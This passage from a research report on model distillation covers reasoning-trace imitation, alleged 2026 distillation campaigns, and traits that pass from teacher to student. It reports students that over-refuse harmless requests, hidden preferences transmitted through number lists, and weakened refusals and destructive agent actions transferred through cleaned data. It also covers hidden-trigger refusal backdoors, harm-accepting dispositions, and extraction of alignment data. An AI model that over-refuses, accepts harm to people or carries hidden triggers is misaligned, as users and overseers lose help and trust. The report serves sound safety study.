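| Relations (if A is taller than B, and so on) | 78.7 | 87.2 | +8.5 |
| Common-sense judgments about causes | 64.8 | 67.1 | +2.3 |

The students gained most on syllogisms and relations, where a careful procedure leads to the answer. On common-sense judgments, three of the six students did worse than the models they were compared with. The 32B student, for example, scored 77.8% against 81.2%. Common sense, like factual recall, depends on what a model has learned about the world, so writing more steps may not help much.

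Epoch AI reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions distilled from its main models. They come close to the originals on many benchmarks but often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A longer trace gives a model more chances to catch a mistake in a calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### What a student learned from 920 solutions

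Hu, Lu and colleagues used far less data than either Orca or DeepSeek. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 solve each one once. They kept every solution, including the 14.6% with wrong answers, and fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on the full set for five epochs. They then compared the fine-tuned model with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning.

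| | Base model | SimpleRL | ORZ | DAPO | 920 R1 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | – | 8,000 | 57,000 | 17,000 | 920 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 93.8 |
| Average length of AIME 2024 answers, in tokens | 1,148 | 1,182 | 10,174 | 7,916 | 13,975 |

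AIME 2025 and HMMT, another school mathematics competition, provide the best evidence here. Both took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the base model can't have seen the problems. DAPO's low MATH500 score may be misleading, because its developers trained it only on problems with whole-number answers.

If R1's solutions were about as long as the student's own AIME 2024 answers, the whole training set came to about 13 million tokens, less than a tenth of the largest Berkeley dataset. A shortage of data therefore can't fully explain why the Berkeley students didn't improve at mathematics. Coverage is a better explanation, because the Berkeley sample of ShareGPT queries had no category for mathematics, while each of the 920 problems came from a competition that the tests also used. In this respect the experiment resembles the local imitation that improved LLaMA's answers on Natural Questions.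 The higher GPQA score suggests some transfer to science, but all three reinforcement-learning models improved on it too, and some of the gain may come from answering in the expected form.

The student was also much stronger than any in the Berkeley study. Qwen2.5-32B has about two and a half times as many parameters as LLaMA 13B, and Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with LLaMA's one trillion. Qwen2.5-32B could already solve nearly half of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, so part of the improvement may be that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes.

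That can't be the whole explanation. On HMMT, the base model solved 10.0% of the problems within eight attempts, and the student solved 34.6% with one. However, the student's average answer on AIME 2024 had more tokens than eight of the base model's answers combined. None of these experiments trained a base model from 2023 on R1's traces, which would help separate the effect of the teacher's answers from that of the student.

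Nor do the results show that imitation beats reinforcement learning in general, because R1 owed its own reasoning to reinforcement learning on a larger scale. They show that a model of this size gained more from R1's solutions than from the reinforcement learning that three open projects had carried out. The researchers later gave the paper a milder title, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*

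### Whether students copy the reasoning or only its surface

A student model's higher scores aren't enough to determine what it learned from its teacher. In *Style over Substance: Distilled Language Models Reason Via Stylistic Replication*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified patterns of wording and structure in successful reasoning traces. They then built one dataset of real traces from reasoning models and another of synthetic traces written to reproduce those patterns. Students trained on the synthetic traces did about as well as those trained on the real ones. Training on synthetic traces improved performance even when the researchers changed them to lead to wrong answers.

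The last result is less surprising given that the loss counts every token of a trace equally, and the final answer may be only a handful of tokens among thousands. A trace with a wrong answer can still demonstrate how to divide up a problem, check a step or try another method. Hu, Lu and colleagues' student also learned from R1's wrong solutions along with the right ones. Both experiments suggest that a student doesn't need a correct final answer in every demonstration, but not that it learns nothing from the steps before the answer.

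"Style" also means something different here than it did for the ChatGPT imitators, because it includes visible habits that can improve the answer. When a model writes "wait" and then rechecks a calculation, the check becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest of the answer. A bulleted list, by contrast, doesn't help a model correctly state whether REINFORCE has a critic.

Hu, Lu and colleagues tested whether their student's performance depended on particular words. The student used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as R1 did, while the DAPO model hardly used them, much like the base model. They then blocked the student from producing these words. Its scores dropped but remained comparable, and it found other ways to express doubt or change its approach. The student had therefore learned something more general than the vocabulary.

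In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a way to make a teacher's answers less useful to copy. They altered the style of the teacher's reasoning while mostly preserving its correct answers, and students consistently learned less from the altered text. This supports Lippmann and Yang's view that the form of a trace matters. But some of the alterations changed the reasoning as well. One inserted an irrelevant problem, and another made the teacher begin a wrong approach before correcting itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that style alone caused students to learn less.

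Hu, Peng and colleagues asked whether students put more effort into harder problems, as their teacher does. They measured a model's effort by the number of tokens in its reasoning and compared it with how long people took over the same problems:

$$r_{\text{align}} = \text{Corr}(\log C_m,\ \log RT_{\text{human}})$$

Here $C_m$ is model $m$'s token count for each problem, and $RT_{\text{human}}$ is people's response time. A high correlation means the model writes more on problems that take people longer. R1's correlation averaged 0.64, while its students' averaged 0.34. Instruction-tuned models of the same size and family that had not learned from R1 averaged 0.53. The students needed about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as those models. Hu, Peng and colleagues describe this as a fixed multiplier that students apply to easy and hard problems alike.

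They conclude that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning without its purpose, and attribute this to fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning preserves long traces only if they tend to lead to correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning gives the same weight to filler as to the step that solves the problem, so the student has no direct signal about which parts were useful.

These results fall somewhere between the mimicry and mastery that the paper's title presents as alternatives. The students were more accurate than the comparison models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%, even though they used their effort less sensibly. Models may also find different problems hard than people do, so a low correlation with human response times needn't mean poor reasoning.

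The "pre-distillation" label is slightly misleading too, because DeepSeek built most of the students from base models, while the comparison uses instruction-tuned ones. The 0.34 and 0.53 are therefore not strictly before-and-after measurements. The token counts cover only the reasoning trace for the students but the complete answer for the other models.

The studies are consistent if student models learn to work at length, check their steps and change approach, which raises their scores on hard problems, but don't become good at judging which problems need this.

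### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

Most of these experiments used data that researchers could describe and count, but the largest reported cases of imitation are allegations about commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Many of the requests concerned agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

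| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges | Abilities and tasks targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, using a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, use of tools |

In September 2026 three US agencies made a broader accusation that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development.

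Anthropic counted exchanges, so their size in tokens has to be estimated. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would mean Moonshot and MiniMax collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The DeepSeek row below uses the same assumption for its 150,000 exchanges. The figure for R1's students is Epoch AI's estimate.

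| Data | Tokens | Compared with the largest Berkeley run |
|---|---|---|
| 920 R1 solutions | about 13 million | 0.1 times |
| Largest Berkeley run | 150 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude | 1.5–4 billion | 10–25 times |
| Data for R1's students | about 4 billion | 27 times |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 | 20 billion | 130 times |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's alleged exchanges | 150–400 billion | 1,000–2,700 times |

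If Lambert's estimate is right, the two largest alleged collections together equal 15% to 40% of the data Meta used to pretrain LLaMA, which is closer to the scale the Berkeley group thought broad imitation would need. But the amount of text is a poor predictor of how much a model improves. The 920 solutions contained perhaps a tenth as much text as the largest Berkeley run used, and they produced a far larger gain on the subject they covered.

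DeepSeek had denied part of the accusation before the agencies made it. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model would have included some AI-written text.

The agencies' evidence on R1 is hard to interpret. They list twelve American models from which DeepSeek allegedly distilled data for "R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. These later models could have contributed to updates of R1, but not to the original R1 or the students described above. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the stated period.

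### Estimates of how much the campaigns helped

Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI, citing Chinese academic and industry papers. Just Security claims only that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

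Lambert thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model's fine-tuning, but he doubts that it was crucial. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have had more than a negligible effect. He also says that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, so a developer can't assume that adding them to the training data will help.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. It compared models distilled from R1 with other models and estimated that the others would need several times as much pretraining to match their scores on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts estimates that vary so widely and also considers broader cases. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers had also improved other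 parts of the process. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut a laboratory's computing costs several-fold, which is probably not enough to offset a rival's tenfold advantage in computing power.

Beren Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026) argues that people have oversold the effect. In his view, a teacher's answers mostly give a student an initial ability that reinforcement learning can build on, and the large gains come from that later training. A laboratory without a teacher could sample many answers from its own model, keep the best and fine-tune on those, though this would take more computing power. He cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without another model's traces. Millidge's company, Zyphra, trains on the outputs of other models, so he has some interest in the argument, just as Anthropic has an interest in restricting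 its competitors.

R1-Zero supports Millidge's view that a teacher is not necessary, but the experiments on smaller models suggest that he may underrate how useful one can be. DeepSeek and Hu, Lu and colleagues both found that Qwen2.5-32B did much better with R1's traces than with reinforcement learning alone. The laboratories accused in 2026 were training much larger models and could do their own reinforcement learning, so they may have benefited less. In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert says that distillation is contributing less to a finished model as developers do more reinforcement learning. He still expects it to help when a model moves into a new field, such as research-level physics.

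The most specific disagreement is about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The US agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any influence as a teacher. Even if the agencies are right about the data, the amount alone doesn't show how much it improved the model.

Some of the alleged exchanges had purposes other than collecting demonstrations. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and the agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work. To isolate the effect of imitation, a laboratory would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's answers, then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies had such a comparison for any of the accused companies'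 models.

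## Refusals, biases and other traits that pass from teacher to student

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a student to copy its teacher's answers, including refusals. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic language and turn down questionable requests, and models fine-tuned on its answers learned both behaviors, as well as its tone and layout. Since 2025, researchers have found that students can also acquire traits that aren't visible in the answers they were trained on.

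### Students that refuse more than their teachers

Gudibande and colleagues tested their imitation models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model into offensive text. The more ChatGPT answers a model had trained on, the less toxic its output was, because it learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. The researchers counted this as a benefit, since a developer with a strong base model could get this behaviour without paying people to write demonstrations. They also warned that imitation models inherit the teacher's biases.

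Wang and colleagues used ToxiGen, which prompts models to produce hateful text about different groups of people. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs from LLaMA after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Source of the answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Dolly | people | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| OpenAssistant | people | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| Mixture of human-written sets | people | 51.8 | 76.9 |
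| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The two Alpaca rows are the best evidence that the teacher matters. Both datasets use the same prompts, and replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's cut toxic output from 58.1% to 1.2% at 13 billion parameters. Whether people or a model wrote the answers explains much less, because OpenAssistant and Dolly are both human-written and their results are far apart.

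ChatGPT itself gave toxic output on 27.7% of the prompts, 11 times as often as the 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT student. GPT-4 did so on 10.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the students overfit to refusing and decline anything even moderately offensive, while OpenAI's models balance refusal against helpfulness.

The fine-tuning loss makes it plausible that a student learns to refuse whole subjects, including harmless questions about them. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so each one in the data makes "I'm sorry" more likely after any prompt about race or religion. The student gets less practice at telling a request for abuse from a question about the history of a slur, because the difference varies from prompt to prompt. A student that had learned when to refuse would answer the history question. ToxiGen can't distinguish that student from one that refuses the whole subject,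 because a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. A test that could distinguish them would also need harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

A student can learn safety behaviour from an over-cautious teacher without becoming over-cautious itself. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student learned its safety behaviour without refusing harmless instructions. SafeSteer uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the student were trained on the teacher's answers.

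Students may also copy the form of a refusal without the reasoning behind it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 refused a request depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, but the two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so this comparison can't confirm it.

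### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A reader can find refusals in a dataset and remove them. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, is harder to guard against. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced it as follows:

1. They gave a teacher model a system message saying that it loved a certain animal, such as cats.
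2. They had the teacher continue short lists of random-looking numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher but never saw the system message.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

In one run, a student trained on 25,800 lists of numbers answered "cat" 87% of the time. Some students also mentioned their teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. Shared web text can't explain this, because the teacher and student began with identical weights and the student's only new training text was numbers.

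One proposed explanation, which Feng and colleagues review, is that words and numbers become entangled inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that "362" is one of those tokens in a particular model. A teacher trained to favor owls would then write 362 slightly more often than usual, and a student that starts from the same weights and learns to write 362 would also become more likely to write "owl". In a model with different weights, 362 might be entangled with "violin" or with no word at all. This would explain why transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model.

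Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer between different base models. Another group reported transfer across models when the teacher answered ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists, even after the group filtered out answers that referred to the teacher's preference. Follow-up work found that the remaining answers still contained subtle hints that people and model judges could often identify, so this transfer may be closer to ordinary learning from text than to transfer through number lists.

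The training method also makes a large difference. The 87% came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank of the matrices $B$ and $A$ limits the number of directions in which $W$ can change, and that run used rank 1, the tightest limit. When Feng and colleagues updated all the weights on the same amount of data, the student said "cat" only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. They suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that helps to predict all the lists, while memorising each list takes a more complex change. They think a low rank and a large dataset both favour the simple change. Because the training method also affects whether a preference transfers, a developer can't judge a dataset's risk from the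 text alone.

### Unsafe habits and conditional behaviour

Training on a teacher's harmless answers can also weaken a student's safety training. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained students only on harmless answers from a teacher with weakened refusals. Each student started from the same model as its teacher. The students took on 25% to 32% of that weakening in one model family and up to 61% in another.

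*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents. Students trained on cleaned records of an unsafe teacher's work became more likely to take a destructive action when instructions were ambiguous, though they still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, since one student scored 65.7% on MMLU, compared with 68.4% for the baseline, and slightly above the baseline on grade-school maths.

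Rare, conditional habits seem to transfer less easily. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Students trained on the teachers' text learned little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' full token probabilities learned much more of it. A habit that rarely appears in the text can still affect those probabilities.

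### Correct answers from teachers with different dispositions

Most developers train on useful answers, often from a teacher with a different base model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a teacher's dispositions still pass to the student under these conditions. They used 22 short scenarios to make one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a goal, and another version less willing. These two models and the original then answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that all three models had answered correctly, so the three datasets had the same questions and accuracy but different teachers.

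They trained three students on each dataset and tested them in workplace scenarios where the model can advance its objective or avoid a stated risk to people. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the risk. The last column gives the results after further training on pairs of better and worse answers about safety, a method called direct preference optimisation.

| Student | Version of the teacher | After distillation | After preference training |
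|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harm-avoiding | 58.7% | not tested |
| Granite-4.1-8B | original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | harm-avoiding | 51.5% | not tested |

Granite is IBM's model, so the disposition had passed from one company's base model to another's. Each comparison used the same questions and the same student, so the differences must come from the teachers' answers. This is strong evidence that the students inherited the disposition from their teachers. But the effect was weaker with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher, and Granite's three students hardly differed. The teacher's version also had no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests in standard refusal tests.

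The signal was concentrated at the roughly 2% of positions where the two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not narrow it. The effect also persisted when another model paraphrased the answers, so rewriting a teacher's answers may not remove its disposition.

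Preference training made all four students safer but did not erase the teacher's influence. The gap between the students of the original and harm-accepting teachers shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Later training can still outweigh that influence, since Granite's student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up avoiding harm more often than the original teacher's student had before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data instead made all four students less safe, and they avoided harm less than 8% of the time.

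Tang and Yen gave their teachers opposite dispositions. Two ordinary commercial models might differ less, and then their students probably would too.

### Similar habits in agents' use of tools

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only the finished models and have to infer how they were trained from their behaviour. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models used tools in simulated customer service. Two agents that both cancel a flight must both call the cancellation tool, so that similarity is not evidence of how they were trained. The researchers therefore counted a tool as mandatory if every model that completed the task had used it, and compared only the optional choices, such as looking up a booking again before cancelling it. They combined this comparison with measures of how models order their tool calls and reuse the results.

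They then tested the combined score on a student whose teacher they knew. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 200 task records from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which had not taught it, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. This is direct evidence that a student inherits its teacher's working habits. A cruder measure, which compares only tool-call sequences, showed similar increases for both models, probably because any agent that improves at a task uses more of the tools the task requires.

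The evidence about commercial models is weaker. Moonshot's Kimi K2 made the same optional choices as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82.6% of cases, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 81.0%. It was also closer to Claude than to GPT-5, so the similarity isn't just due to good agents behaving alike. Yang and colleagues interpret this as Kimi K2 inheriting Claude's behavior, which would fit allegations that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs.

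However, the 82.6% applies to Kimi K2 in its reasoning mode. In its ordinary mode it agreed with Claude in only 70.2% of cases, less than GPT-5 did (71.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning agreed with its own reasoning mode in only 79.1% of cases. The measure clearly depends on more than a model's ancestry. Kimi K2 could also have picked up Claude-like habits from transcripts on the public web, or from training tasks that resembled Anthropic's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their measures on publicly deployed models known to be distilled.

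### A teacher's own training data

A teacher may pass on examples from its own training as well as its habits. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model generated both a question and a reply. The researchers then searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the one closest in meaning to the generated text.

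Many of the invented exchanges were nearly identical to training examples. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, answer and working as the original but four different wrong options. It scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but 0.699 for similarity of characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a memorised text. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters would miss at least nine-tenths of the cases. They also trained a base model on extracted data and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

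They argue that distillation is therefore partly indirect training on the teacher's own dataset. If so, a student of a proprietary model might learn from demonstrations that the teacher's developer had paid people to write, and "model-written" would not fully describe its data. The experiments show that open models repeat training examples when given an almost empty prompt, but not how often this happens when a teacher answers real requests. Outsiders also can't normally control the markers in a closed model. A close match between two companies' models would be weak evidence of leakage, since both could have learned the same problem from the web.

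### One teacher or many writers

When one model writes all the demonstrations, its tendencies can skew every answer in the same direction. Human writers have biases too, but these differ from person to person, so some should cancel out. None of these studies tested this by comparing one teacher with many writers on the same prompts. The ToxiGen results show that having many writers doesn't make a dataset neutral. Dolly's writers were colleagues at one company and probably had little reason to send each other hateful requests, so the dataset may contain few refusals for a student to learn from.

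Developers who train on a model's answers need to check more than whether the answers are correct, because Tang and Yen's were all correct and still transferred a trait. They can test the teacher's behaviour before collecting data and the student's after training, in situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's should reduce transfer of the kind seen in the number lists, but it did not prevent imprinting. When Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's, the student avoided harm more often and its accuracy did not change significantly.

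## Human-written and model-written answers compared

Developers can avoid a teacher model's traits by training on human-written answers, if those answers make an equally good model. The early evidence is hard to interpret because the datasets of human-written answers also differed from the model-written ones in their prompts, subjects and answer lengths. Later experiments that controlled for more of these differences suggest that human examples are especially valuable on narrow tasks with their own conventions. It has also become harder to be sure that a paid writer's answer was written by a person and not a model.

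### Twelve datasets on the same base model

Wang and colleagues combined the best of their twelve datasets into two mixtures. The human mixture consists of Dolly, OpenAssistant, Flan V2 and CoT (academic problems with human-written worked solutions). The combined mixture adds ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, which contain answers from OpenAI's models. The table gives results for LLaMA 13B.

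| Test | Base model | Human mixture | ShareGPT only | Combined mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples | 42.3 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Grade-school maths | 14.5 | 38.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| TyDiQA, passage supplied | 43.2 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 45.6 |
| HumanEval, any of 10 attempts | 28.6 | 25.0 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | – | 35.0 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
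| Average of the six | – | 39.2 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

Human data scored higher on maths and multilingual questions, while ShareGPT scored higher on coding and open-ended requests. ShareGPT had a higher overall average than the human mixture only because of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4's bias toward long answers raised its score. Averaged over the other five tests, the human mixture scored 40.1, ShareGPT 36.3 and the combined mixture 42.9. The combined mixture had the highest average with or without AlpacaEval, but it has about twice as many examples as the human mixture and nearly three times as many as ShareGPT.

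At 65 billion parameters, the model trained on the human mixture scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than the model trained on the combined one on four of the five tests with known answers, and lower only on coding. But when expert annotators compared the two models' answers, the model-written data gave what Wang and colleagues call a large boost. They conclude that the human-written datasets are lacking in comparison. The benchmark scores suggest that those datasets mostly lacked good examples of how to answer an open-ended request, along with some code.

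### Differences other than authorship

Flan V2 and CoT make up 80% of the human mixture, so its results reflect training on academic tasks more than training on people's answers to a chatbot's users. CoT alone raised the maths score to 40.0, higher than the whole human mixture did. Dolly and OpenAssistant reached 18.0 and 15.0, well below ShareGPT's 27.0. The human mixture's lead in maths therefore came from worked solutions. That lead shrank as the base model grew, from 16 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.5 at 13 billion, 4.5 at 30 billion and 1 at 65 billion. Larger base models may need less training in writing out the steps.

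On TyDiQA, answer length seems to matter more than who wrote the answers. Training on OpenAssistant's human-written answers, which average 212 tokens, lowered the score from 43.2 to 33.4, close to the 30.5 from training on ShareGPT. GPT-3 wrote Self-Instruct's answers, but they average only 29 tokens, and the model trained on them scored 41.3. The scoring penalises extra words, which would explain the difference. Dolly doesn't quite fit this pattern, since its answers are longer than Alpaca's but the model trained on them scored 46.5. Dolly's prompts are about four times as long as Alpaca's, perhaps because many include a passage to read, as TyDiQA's do.

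The academic tasks, with their short answers, also lowered the human mixture's coding score. Dolly and OpenAssistant raised the HumanEval score slightly above the base model's, to 31.0 and 31.9, while CoT lowered it to 23.7 and Flan V2 to 16.8. The academic tasks lowered the mixture's AlpacaEval win rate too. OpenAssistant alone won 58.1% of its comparisons, against 35.0% for the full mixture, which includes it.

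ShareGPT also had a large advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative 60.0% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the model trained on the human mixture. Results for the individual human-written sets again varied widely, from 25.1% for SuperNI, another academic collection, to 48.6% for OpenAssistant.

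Scores varied much more within each group than between ShareGPT and the human mixture, whose averages differed by 2.8 points. Individual human-written sets averaged between 20.9 and 36.9 on the six main tests, and model-written sets between 21.8 and 42.0. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's, on the same Alpaca prompts, raised the average from 29.0 to 37.6. Knowing only whether people or a model wrote the answers would have been little help to a developer choosing among these datasets. Ren and colleagues later ran a fairer test, with both kinds of answer to the same questions.

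### LIMA's 1,000 examples against Alpaca's 52,000

The best-known early result in favour of human answers came from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used only 1,000 examples, most of them from websites where people answer each other's questions.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
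| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Academic text tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used strict criteria to select its training material. It included Stack Exchange answers only if they had a score of at least 10, were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and neither used the first person nor referred to other answers. Its researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone suited to an assistant, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

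Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on these examples to make LIMA, and separately fine-tuned it on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers compared the two models' answers to 300 prompts and preferred LIMA's more often. In 65% of cases, they also rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's data.

Alpaca has 52 times as many examples as LIMA but only about five times as much answer text, because its answers average 65 tokens and LIMA's average about 685. The test favoured LIMA somewhat, because members of the LIMA team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. A separate group within the team wrote the training prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had significant contact and shared some assumptions. The crowd workers' preference for LIMA is mainly evidence of how helpful its answers seemed, not how accurate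 they were.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also compares two sets of human-written answers. One LLaMA 7B model was trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the models' answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. Since people wrote both sets, the result shows that filtering can improve a dataset even when all the answers are human-written.

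### The longest answers in Alpaca

If selection was LIMA's main advantage, a good selection from Alpaca might match it. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a very simple rule, keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest answers regardless of quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a version of ChatGPT, had rated most of them 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 that an earlier project required when selecting examples from Alpaca.

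A Llama-2-7B model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers won 46.3% of its comparisons with one trained on LIMA and lost 28.3%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise each of the Alpaca answers and rewrite it with the same content but better structure and detail. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores out of ten on MT-Bench.

| Test and base model | All of Alpaca | LIMA | Longest 1,000 from Alpaca | Longest 1,000, rewritten |
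|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-7B | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.16 | 6.00 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-13B | 3.90 | 5.64 | 4.80 | 8.44 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | 3.42 | 6.76 | 7.13 | 11.74 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | 3.74 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B | 5.40 | 5.18 | 5.32 | 6.09 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 5.35 | 6.18 | 5.80 | 6.00 |

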